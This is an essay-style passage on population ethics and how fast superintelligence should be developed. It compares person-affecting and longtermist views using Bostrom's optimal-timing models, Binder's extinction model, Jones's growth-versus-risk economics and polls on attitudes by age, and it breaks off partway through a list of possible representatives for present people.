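# Compromise over the pace of AI development between person-affecting and longtermist views

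## Why do the two views disagree about the pace of AI?

The pace of AI development is how fast companies and governments build and deploy more capable AI systems. The dispute centres on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task. Such a system might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but it might also escape human control and kill everyone. How fast to develop it depends partly on how likely these outcomes are. It is also a moral question, because delay and haste put different people at stake. If the cures come late, people alive today will die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If haste leads to human extinction, future generations will never exist.

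The choice is now practical. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace for their models.

### Whose lives count

Person-affecting views belong to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the field, sums up their core idea with the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The main rival is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. On this view, a hundred people at a well-being level of 10 are just as good as two hundred at level 5.

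In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows how far apart the two views can be. A donor with $4,500 can save a child from malaria, which adds about 70 years of good life. The donor could instead fund work against nuclear war, which would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion future lives, the second gift adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years. Someone who only adds up years should choose the second gift. A person-affecting donor can reply that the two sums don't measure the same thing, because the child already exists and the future people need never exist.

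Person-affecting views differ over who counts. Presentists count only people who exist now. Necessitarians count everyone whose existence does not depend on the choice at hand, including people not yet born who will exist anyway. This matters a good deal for AI, because counting the wider group makes delay look less harmful. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2050 instead of 2030. A presentist weighs twenty years of deaths among today's population against only the lower risk. A necessitarian may also count a child born in 2040, who loses little by the delay and gains from a safer launch.

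However, a policy large enough to move the arrival of superintelligence by decades would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so before long almost no child born under that policy would also be born under the alternative. What Thornley calls narrow views would then exclude these children from the protected group, while wide views would include them because each child born under one policy has a counterpart under the other. Most arguments about AI timing are limited to people already alive, which avoids this complication.

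Part of the appeal of person-affecting views is that they don't make extreme demands of living people. In another of Thornley's cases, expected total utilitarianism (the theory that we should maximise the expected sum of well-being) requires everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living, for a chance below one in a million of securing a long and good future. Person-affecting views do not require this sacrifice. But presentism, taken strictly, implies that it makes no difference whether people born a century from now live in bliss or in torment.

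Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, loosely define longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is among the most important moral tasks people now face. The argument starts from the number of people who could live in the future. In Thornley's *Summary* of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's case for a strong version, even a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, at ten billion lives a century, gives an expected 100 trillion future lives. Extinction would permanently prevent all future lives.

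Someone can hold a person-affecting view and still be a longtermist. Thornley points out that the values built into a superintelligence could determine whether the far future contains a great many bad lives, and preventing bad lives matters even to people who see no loss in good lives that never begin. The sharp conflict over pace is therefore only between those who count the absence of future good lives as an enormous loss and those who do not.

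### The argument from astronomical waste

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) sets out both sides of this conflict. It begins with an apparent case for extreme haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at any time. Each second of delay in settling it would then forfeit the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If computers powered by those stars could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. It seems, then, that a utilitarian should work for faster technology above almost everything else.

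Bostrom then reverses the conclusion. Delay postpones the start of a very long future, whereas an existential catastrophe would destroy humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could realistically cause last years or decades. So for a total utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

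The arithmetic is short. Let a surviving civilisation have T years available and produce value at a steady rate, and let p be its chance of surviving. Launching now has an expected value of pT. Waiting d years to raise the chance of survival by δ has an expected value of (p + δ)(T − d). The two are equal when

d = δT / (p + δ).

If T is one billion years and δ is 0.01, d is at least ten million years, because p + δ cannot exceed 1. The star counts drop out of the calculation, so only the length of the future matters. The result holds as long as waiting does not itself add risk.

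The paper's less-cited last part reaches a different conclusion for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. In the first of Bostrom's two cases, nobody now alive will live long enough to enjoy the wealth of a spacefaring civilisation. Each living person would then lose about 40 years of life on average if humanity went extinct. That would be a huge disaster, but roughly as large as world poverty or disease, so reducing existential risk becomes one important cause among several.

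In the second case, some people now alive might survive to share in that future because medicine learns to halt ageing in time. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. If very long lives and greatly enlarged minds would keep adding to a person's well-being, even a small chance of them is worth an enormous amount to people now alive. Both extinction and dying of old age in the meantime would destroy that chance, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the two dangers. Bostrom concluded that she should emphasise speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety. He has since built explicit timing models of this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026).

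### Barnett's case for acceleration

The writer Matthew Barnett defends faster AI development on behalf of people alive today, who stand to gain better medicine and much greater prosperity. Barnett still thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one percentage point would not.

A rough count of deaths supports both judgements. About 170,000 people die each day, according to Bostrom's 2026 paper, or 62 million a year. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. Waiting ten years to lower the risk by one point would therefore lose about 620 million lives to save an expected 80 million. Barnett's estimate of the deaths from a decade's delay is higher, at nearly a billion. If waiting one year lowered the risk by ten points, it would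 save an expected 800 million lives and lose 62 million. The losses and gains are equal when lowering the risk by one point takes about fifteen months. Bostrom's total utilitarian would accept a delay of more than ten million years for the same reduction.

The fifteen-month figure depends on counting every death equally, although ordinary mortality falls mostly on the old and extinction would also kill the young. It also depends on superintelligence ending death from ordinary causes at once. If cures took decades to develop and reach people, a year's delay would cause fewer deaths. Barnett responds to doubts about the benefits by arguing that anyone who doubts them should also doubt the dangers, because an AI able to invent the technology to kill everyone could also invent the technology to cure them.

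Barnett gives two reasons for not counting the far future. The first is that nobody can predict it. Experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and no government would accept a ruinous war because somebody had calculated benefits a billion years away. The usual longtermist reply is that extinction differs from a housing policy because we can know it is permanent without forecasting the next billion years in detail.

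Barnett's other reason is that AI systems that killed humanity would presumably survive and might settle the galaxy themselves, whereas an asteroid that killed humanity might leave a dead planet. On this account, an AI catastrophe would be terrible for eight billion people but would not rule out a future civilisation, so Bostrom's argument does not straightforwardly apply. Critics object that such systems might not be conscious, or might care about nothing that people have reason to value. Barnett sees no good grounds for assuming either. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, since uncertainty about the worth of an AI civilisation is no reason to treat it as a full replacement for a human one, and even a modest chance that it would be worthless puts a vast amount of future value at risk. A strict presentist can ignore this dispute, because presentism gives no moral weight to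 anyone born later.

### Moral and factual disagreement

Barnett's preference for speed also rests on beliefs about the world. Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and that delay would do little to reduce the risk because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe largely through use, as people found and fixed faults. Different beliefs would lead someone with the same moral concern to favour a different policy. Barnett accepts that anyone who thinks extinction is highly likely has good reason to want delay for their own sake.

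In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, aged 58, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and writes about the prospect of dying in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. That fear does not depend on a theory about unborn generations.

Longtermists can end up on either side as well. Bostrom's total utilitarian wants the lowest existential risk, and the slowest path is not always the safest. Suppose waiting twenty years would cut the risk from AI by two percentage points but add three points of risk from engineered pandemics or nuclear war. A longtermist should then want AI sooner. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth raises near-term danger but improves the odds of long-run survival, because societies grow rich enough to pay for safety sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*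 similarly suggests that an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, a result that surprised its author. The author adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

The two kinds of disagreement can be told apart by supposing that both parties accept the same estimates of how dangerous a launch would be today, how fast waiting would reduce the danger, how soon the cures would come and what else might go wrong in the meantime. Häggström and Barnett might then agree on much, but Barnett and a total utilitarian would still disagree. If waiting ten more years reduced the risk by exactly one percentage point, Barnett would launch and the total utilitarian would wait. A bargain between moral views might help with this second kind of disagreement, because evidence can't settle it as it can narrow the first.

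### What "slowing down" can mean

The parties also need to know what they are bargaining over, and public statements conflate several policies. Slowing means development continues at a lower rate. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The signatories ask for the ability to slow down but do not propose a particular speed.

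A bounded pause has an end date set in advance. The best-known proposal is an open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it and the laboratories ignored it, according to the EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. A person-affecting negotiator can estimate the harm of such a pause before it begins, because its length limits the number of deaths it could cause, but a longtermist has no assurance that six months will be enough.

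A conditional pause starts or ends when specified evidence appears. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that scientists and public figures had signed a statement organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025. The full text, published by the institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. This is a conditional pause with no limit on its length, although headlines called it a ban. A condition can also determine when a pause starts. The AI company Anthropic wrote in an essay quoted by Lawfare that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

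Proposals to ban superintelligence are less often permanent than the word "ban" suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Both moral views give reasons against a permanent ban. Everyone now alive would forgo whatever life extension only superintelligence could bring. And if humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of what it could become, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

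That leaves a wide range between launching at once and never launching. Adding up value across the two views would let the longtermist's stakes determine every answer, because they are so large. In bargaining, by contrast, each side can refuse a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. Would two parties bargaining on those terms choose something in between, such as a fixed delay or a pause tied to evidence, and would they keep to it?

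## How long would each view wait if it decided alone?

Before two parties can bargain over a delay, each has to work out how long it would wait if it decided alone. Both can do this with simple mathematical models in which superintelligence launches on a single date. The best date is the one that maximizes the expected remaining life of people alive today, on a person-affecting view, or the chance that humanity survives, on a longtermist view.

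### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins his 2026 paper with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he supposes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases expected remaining life when

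(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom compares the launch to an operation that may kill a patient who will otherwise die of severe heart disease. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

The 97% figure depends heavily on a successful launch curing ageing. If it raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same test would allow a risk of up to 33%. Both figures also apply only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. A heart patient who expects a better surgeon next year has a reason to wait, even if surgery today would be better than no surgery.

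### When waiting makes the launch safer

Bostrom's next model adds that option. Launch risk falls while safety research continues, but people go on dying in the meantime. The model has four inputs:

- p₀ is the launch risk today.
- r is the rate at which launch risk falls. If it falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives r = 0.105.
- m₀ is background mortality, the yearly chance that a living person dies before the launch. An average of 40 remaining years gives 1/40, or 2.5%.
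- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400.

A launch after t years carries a risk of p₀e^(−rt). A person alive today survives until then with probability e^(−m₀t), and can expect another 1/m₁ years if the launch succeeds. Adding the years lived before the launch gives an expected remaining life of

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The optimal delay is the value of t that makes this as large as possible:

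t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Otherwise, people should wait until launch risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). After that, the risk of dying while waiting longer outweighs the added safety.

As a running example, suppose launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. With Bostrom's values for mortality, the optimal delay is 0.67 years, or about eight months. After that delay, the launch would still have an 18.6% chance of killing everyone. Waiting raises expected remaining life only from 1,120 years to 1,121.

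As safety progress gets faster, the best wait first lengthens and then shortens. If launch risk fell by only 1% a year, waiting would gain so little that people should launch immediately. At 50% a year they should wait 2.6 years, and at 90% only 1.3, because most of the improvement would come early. Bostrom finds that long delays are optimal only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. In most of his other cases, the best delay is less than ten years.

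The model's delay is too short because it simplifies mortality to a constant 2.5% a year. At that rate, 200 million of the eight billion people alive today would die in the first year, but the actual number is about 62 million. Most people now alive face a low risk of death that climbs steeply in old age. The timing depends on the death rate around the launch date, and putting the actual rate of about 0.8% into the formula gives a delay of 11 years instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Still, eight months is at the low end of what a person-affecting view could support, even before allowing for differences between old and young. The running example keeps Bostrom's 2.5% so that it remains comparable with his results.

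### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then considers people who value a year of life less the further away it is. This discounting reduces the value of centuries of extra life much more than the value of surviving the next decade, so it favours waiting. For the running example, Bostrom's tables give delays of 1.7, 2.6 and 3.8 years at discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%.

Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the optimal delay would drop to zero at all three discount rates, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. Without discounting, even an infinitely good life after launch would shorten the wait only from eight months to about five, because people must still survive the launch to enjoy it.

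Risk aversion, by contrast, favors a longer wait. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value the next ten years more than ten years added to an already long life. Bostrom takes a moderate degree of this preference from studies in health economics. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, this much risk aversion raises the optimal delay in the running example from zero to about a year. None of these adjustments raises it to four years.

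### The longtermist's delay

Bostrom left the impersonal side of the question for future work, but his paper cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that fits it well. Binder assumes that humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, d, from everything other than superintelligence, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A successful launch ends that risk, and a failed one ends humanity. The aim is to maximise the chance of getting through both the wait and the launch:

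S(t) = e^(−dt)(1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

The optimal delay is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(d + r)/d].

On the longtermist view, as in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, the size of the future doesn't affect how long to wait, and a few decades of delay hardly matter in themselves. The only reason to hurry is that something other than AI might destroy humanity first.

If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, the longtermist in the running example waits 29 years and launches when the launch risk has fallen to 0.9%. Humanity's chance of survival is then 96%, compared with 81% if the launch came after eight months. But for people alive today, a 29-year wait would cut expected remaining life from 1,121 years to 692, because about half of them would die before the launch. A five-year delay would take only about 27 years off their expected remaining life and raise humanity's chance of survival to 88%.

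Apart from the small term m₁, the two formulas differ only in whether they use the yearly chance that a person dies or the yearly chance that humanity dies out. In the running example, the first is 25 times the second. The moral disagreement affects the calculation only through the choice between these two numbers.

### What changes the gap

The table shows how both optimal delays respond when one figure in the running example changes.

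| Change | People alive today | Longtermist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 29 years |
| Launch risk today is 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| Other extinction risk is 1% a year | 0.7 years | 8 years |
| Other extinction risk is 0.01% a year | 0.7 years | 51 years |
| Launch risk falls by 50% a year | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| Launch risk falls by 1% a year | 0 years | 79 years |
| Average remaining life after launch is 60 years | 11 years | 29 years |

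Raising the risk of launching AI today from 20% to 50% lengthens both delays by 8.7 years, so the gap between them stays at about 28 years. Agreeing on how dangerous AI is today would therefore not bring the two sides closer on timing, as long as both already wanted some delay.

Fast safety progress nearly closes the gap between the two views, because launch risk soon becomes low enough for both. A higher risk from other sources also narrows it, by giving the longtermist a reason to hurry. That risk is very hard to estimate, but an estimate of 1% a year rather than 0.1% shortens the longtermist's delay by 21 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, those alive today should wait 11 years. The person-affecting case for haste therefore depends on superintelligence curing ageing, rather than modestly improving medicine.

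All these results assume that safety research reduces launch risk by the same proportion every year and that nobody learns anything during the wait that would change the plan.

Binder's model also assumes that a failed launch destroys everything of value. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* challenges this assumption, arguing, as Barnett does, that AI systems might build a civilisation of their own. If the formula counts an AI civilisation as worth half as much as a human one, the longtermist's delay in the running example falls from 29 years to 22. The objection therefore weakens the longtermist case for delay, but removes it only if the AI civilisation would be worth at least 95% as much.

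### Growth against extinction

Advanced AI could make people richer as well as extend their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk people should accept for greater wealth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it. As people grow richer, another year of growth matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using it.

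Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. With growth at 10% and risk at 1%, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly marginal utility diminishes, meaning how much less each extra dollar adds to well-being than the one before.

If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer. In Jones's middle case, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead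 of 1%, society should not use the AI at all under any of his assumptions.

In his second model, the choice is between adopting AI permanently, with a single extinction risk at the start, and never adopting it. If AI only raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk in the middle case is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer life does not lose value as extra consumption does, and Jones describes it as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Like Bostrom, he finds that large gains in lifespan can justify a great deal of risk, while wealth alone justifies little unless people go on valuing it highly as they become rich.

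Jones also gives more weight to future generations by discounting their welfare less. The acceptable risk then shrinks towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises above 90% if it halves the death rate, because every later generation would also live longer and the population would be larger. This result assumes a choice between launching now and never launching, so it doesn't give longtermists a reason to hurry if they can wait for a safer launch. Waiting would still secure the longer lives for nearly all future generations.

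Houlden (2024) extends *'The AI Dilemma'* by adding ordinary economic growth and the possibility of a pause. If the economy also grows by 2% a year without AI, society gains less from taking the risk of using it, and in one case the time it should use AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises total welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the other cases, delaying growth loses more welfare than the added safety gains.

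### Is a chance of extinction like a number of deaths?

Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. Bostrom's model does the same, and he notes in a footnote that launch risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies.

Critics object that the go/no-go test treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 97% of humanity today to give the other 3% 1,400 more years of life. Almost anyone would find the killing monstrous. Someone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the launch is worse still, because the survivors of the killing could rebuild and have children. The objection also applies to the later models, where the optimal launch risk of 18.6% in the running example would correspond to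 killing about 1.5 billion people.

Bostrom replied in an online discussion that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the point at which launching stops increasing life expectancy, and his later models add considerations that the first leaves out. He also thought the two cases might differ morally. Killing people selected by lottery may be worse than allowing a technology to develop. A lottery also leaves some people with centuries of life and others with none, which matters to anyone who objects to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

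The point about inequality is fair. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is less convincing, because those who launch a system known to carry such a risk are also doing something to others. Neither reply addresses the point about future generations. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can dismiss that point, but only by giving no weight to whether humanity continues.

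### What people want besides longer lives

Many people hold a less strict view than the one in Bostrom's calculation, which counts the length and quality of people's lives. They also want their children to flourish and the world to go on after them. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for those already alive. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and a young man might want an earlier one for the sake of his parents. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

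Häggström objects that this leaves out his own concern for future generations, and that most people's preferences are nothing like those in the model. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. A defender of the model could answer that people misjudge what is good for them, but Häggström considers it paternalistic to override their wishes for that reason, and he cannot support doing so in this case.

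Bostrom has defended the narrower focus by pointing out that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and spend far more on their current citizens. His critics replied that governments do plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life.

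Both sides can be right, since people may care about future generations, but much less than they care about themselves. Suppose people in the running example would give up a tenth of their expected remaining life to make humanity's survival more likely. They could then wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and launch risk would fall from 18.6% to 6.4%. They would give up many years, about 112 out of 1,121, but nearly all of those would come from the centuries that a successful launch would add.

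Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a launch should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that the patient normally decides whether to have surgery, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the decision without settling who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it means that the optimal delay cannot by itself justify a launch, because someone who would benefit from an operation may still refuse it.

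Bostrom also said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of morality. He suggested that it might be one part of a more plausible view, or a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different moral theories have representatives. Häggström fears that policymakers will ignore such qualifications and read the paper as a recommendation to hurry. Bostrom accepted that people might quote it that way, although the paper states that its analysis does not support any particular policy.

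## How do age and health change the delay a person should want?

The eight-month delay in the running example suits someone with 40 years left, the average among people alive today. That average includes schoolchildren and hospice patients. They all count on a person-affecting view, but waiting affects them very differently.

### Ten years left or sixty

Bostrom's timing formula can be applied to one person by replacing the average background mortality with that person's own. Someone with about 10 years left has a 10% chance of dying each year, and someone with about 60 years left has a 1.7% chance. The other values are the same as in the running example.

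| Average years left | Best delay if launch risk is 20% today | Best delay if launch risk is 50% today | Launch risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 years | 0.3 years | 48% |
| 40 | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 13% |

A delay can also hurt one person much more than it helps another. Suppose launch risk is 20% today and everyone waits four years, the delay that suits a person with 60 years left. That person's expected remaining life rises from 1,120 years to 1,142. For a person with 10 years left, it falls from 1,120 to 816.

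The simplifying assumption of constant mortality is most misleading for the young. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have a 0.07% chance of dying each year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has that chance, so the launch would barely lower her risk of dying until she began to age.

A more realistic assumption is that the yearly chance of death starts at 0.07% at age 20 and doubles every ten years. A 20-year-old can then expect to live about 59 more years, and an 83-year-old ten. Each should still wait until launch risk falls to (m − m₁)/(m + r), but m is now the person's death rate at that moment. If launch risk is 20% today, the 83-year-old should still launch at once, while the 20-year-old should wait 21 years instead of four. Even if the 20-year-old gives no weight to future generations, her preferred delay is closer to the longtermist's 29 years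 than to the 83-year-old's zero.

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, and the same goes for the numbers here. But under any realistic death rates, young and old people should want very different delays.

### Illness, poverty and unhappiness

Age matters only because it raises the risk of death, so a 25-year-old with a fatal illness has the same reason to hurry as an 83-year-old. Bostrom says people who are poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

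As in the running example, how much this matters depends on discounting, and unhappiness is a strong reason for haste only for someone who also discounts the future. For a person with 60 years left, at constant mortality and a launch risk of 20%, a life ten times as good after the launch shortens the best delay only from 4.0 years to 3.7 without discounting. At a discount rate of 3%, the same person should wait six years if life after the launch is no better than now, and should not wait at all if it is twice as good.

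Populations in poor countries are younger, but Bostrom argues that their youth doesn't fully offset their higher death rates. People there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait. That gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

This argument assumes that the poor would receive the cures. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit most from a launch. Someone who never received the cures would share the risk of extinction without getting the extra centuries, so they would have little selfish reason to want a launch. Many people doubt that the benefits would be shared. In a May 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone (YouGov, 2026).

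### Who counts as worse off?

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view generally favours an earlier launch, partly because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. But it is not obvious whether an 80-year-old is worse off than a 30-year-old, and he considers several ways to decide.

One way to judge who is worse off is to count the years each person has left. By this measure old people are worse off, and giving them priority shortens the delay.

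Counting the years a person has already lived has the opposite effect, because the young have lived fewer. Bostrom rejects this measure using the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

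Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare total lifespans, which treats those two patients equally. In rich countries, this measure probably gives priority to people of around 80, because children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and people of 100 have already lived longer than most children will. That would shorten the delay, though perhaps not by much, since the differences in total lifespan are modest. They would become large if medicine were going to defeat ageing without superintelligence in, say, 30 years, because anyone who died before then would miss out on a far longer life. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the comparison, and he doesn't reach a conclusion.

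On the last measure, which he calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This lengthens the delay considerably, because it removes most of the value of living for centuries and gives the young the most to lose. Suppose years after 70 count for nothing, life after the launch is no better than now, and the only choice is between launching today and never launching. The 20-year-old with realistic death rates should then accept a launch risk of no more than about 6%. If every year counts equally, she should accept up to 96%.

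### Is a life full at seventy?

Bostrom thinks people who hold the full cup view confuse old age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and pain. If superintelligence restored people to youthful health, he sees no reason for their lives to lose value after 70 years. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

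Surveys partly support him. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 64% of respondents would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline, yet 61% would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could. Many people seem to object more to frailty than to long life. But when Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2013 about treatments for dramatically longer lives, 56% said they would not want them.

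The full cup resembles an older idea in medical ethics, the "fair innings" argument. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes a feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of healthy life, often put at 70 years. On this view, anyone who dies sooner has been "cheated", and anyone who lives longer is "living on borrowed time". Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* quotes a more limited version from the philosopher John Harris, which holds that doctors should not prolong the lives of people in or near old age when doing so would require sacrificing younger lives.

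Neither version depends on life after 70 having little value. An 85-year-old may have a great deal to live for and still have a weaker claim than a 20-year-old when only one of them can be saved. Bostrom's evidence about hospital patients therefore counts against the full cup but does little to weaken fair innings. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a failed launch would kill the old as well. But an early launch mainly saves people who would otherwise die during the wait, most of them old, and it does so by exposing the young to a higher risk of extinction. Harris's principle gives some reason to object to that.

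Bostrom notes that if living to 500 became normal, the fair innings would presumably rise to 500, whereas the full cup would stay at about 70. If a normal life lasted 1,400 years, then on the fair innings view someone who died at 83 would have been cheated almost as badly as someone who died at 20, and the preference for the young would nearly disappear.

The fair innings argument therefore depends heavily on which life span counts as normal. *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* criticises the usual definition, life expectancy at birth, as an inadequate basis for treating generations equally. Today's life span seems the better standard for a decision made before the launch, since nobody can yet count on a longer one. By that standard, fair innings is still a reason for a longer delay even if the full cup idea is mistaken.

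### Children, parents and grandparents

Bostrom suggests that concern for younger and older relatives roughly cancels out. If everyone receives about the same amount of love in total, counting it adds equal weight to everyone's interests and leaves the best date unchanged. He points out that the very old have outlived many of their friends and that the very young have not yet made many. But children usually have parents and grandparents, who may well care more about the child than the child cares about them. If so, counting that love favours more delay.

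Caring about younger relatives can lengthen the delay an older person should want, but it does not always do so. With realistic death rates and a launch risk of 20%, the 83-year-old should still want to launch at once if she cares about one 20-year-old grandchild exactly as much as herself, because she would lose slightly more by waiting than the grandchild would gain. If she has three such grandchildren, she should want to wait between four and five years.

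Häggström finds concern for future generations missing from this reasoning. That concern favours delay until launch risk is very low, because nobody born later will die of old age during the wait, so waiting has no obvious downside for them.

### What people of different ages tell pollsters

Older people in the United States are not the keenest on speed, which suggests that self-interest of this kind does not drive public opinion. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults in which 61% to 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov found that, contrary to the model's prediction, older people were more likely to say development was too fast (79% of those aged 65 and over, compared with 64% of adults under 30).

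Very few people of any age want AI to develop faster. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of respondents thought development was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow.

Young adults are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effects on society, though they are no more worried about its pace. In the Pew survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Older people were more often unsure. Only 17% of the older group expected AI to benefit them personally, so few of them can be counting on it to save their lives.

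These polls are a weak test of the model, because they asked about AI in general, which may have led respondents to think about jobs, and did not offer a choice between launch dates for a system that might cure ageing. Bostrom also warns that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, because they disagree about the facts, care about others or misjudge what would benefit them. None of the polls reported the answers of seriously ill people, so they do not test his prediction about the sick. They do undermine any claim that old people are demanding haste. A negotiator who argues for speed on old people's behalf is relying on a calculation of their interests that most of them don't appear to agree with.

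### Who should speak for the living?

In a bargain with longtermists, someone has to represent present people, and the choice of representative could move the preferred delay by more than a decade. With a launch risk of 20% today and realistic death rates, the main candidates would ask for the following:

- A representative of the worst off, meaning those with the fewest years left, would ask for an immediate launch.
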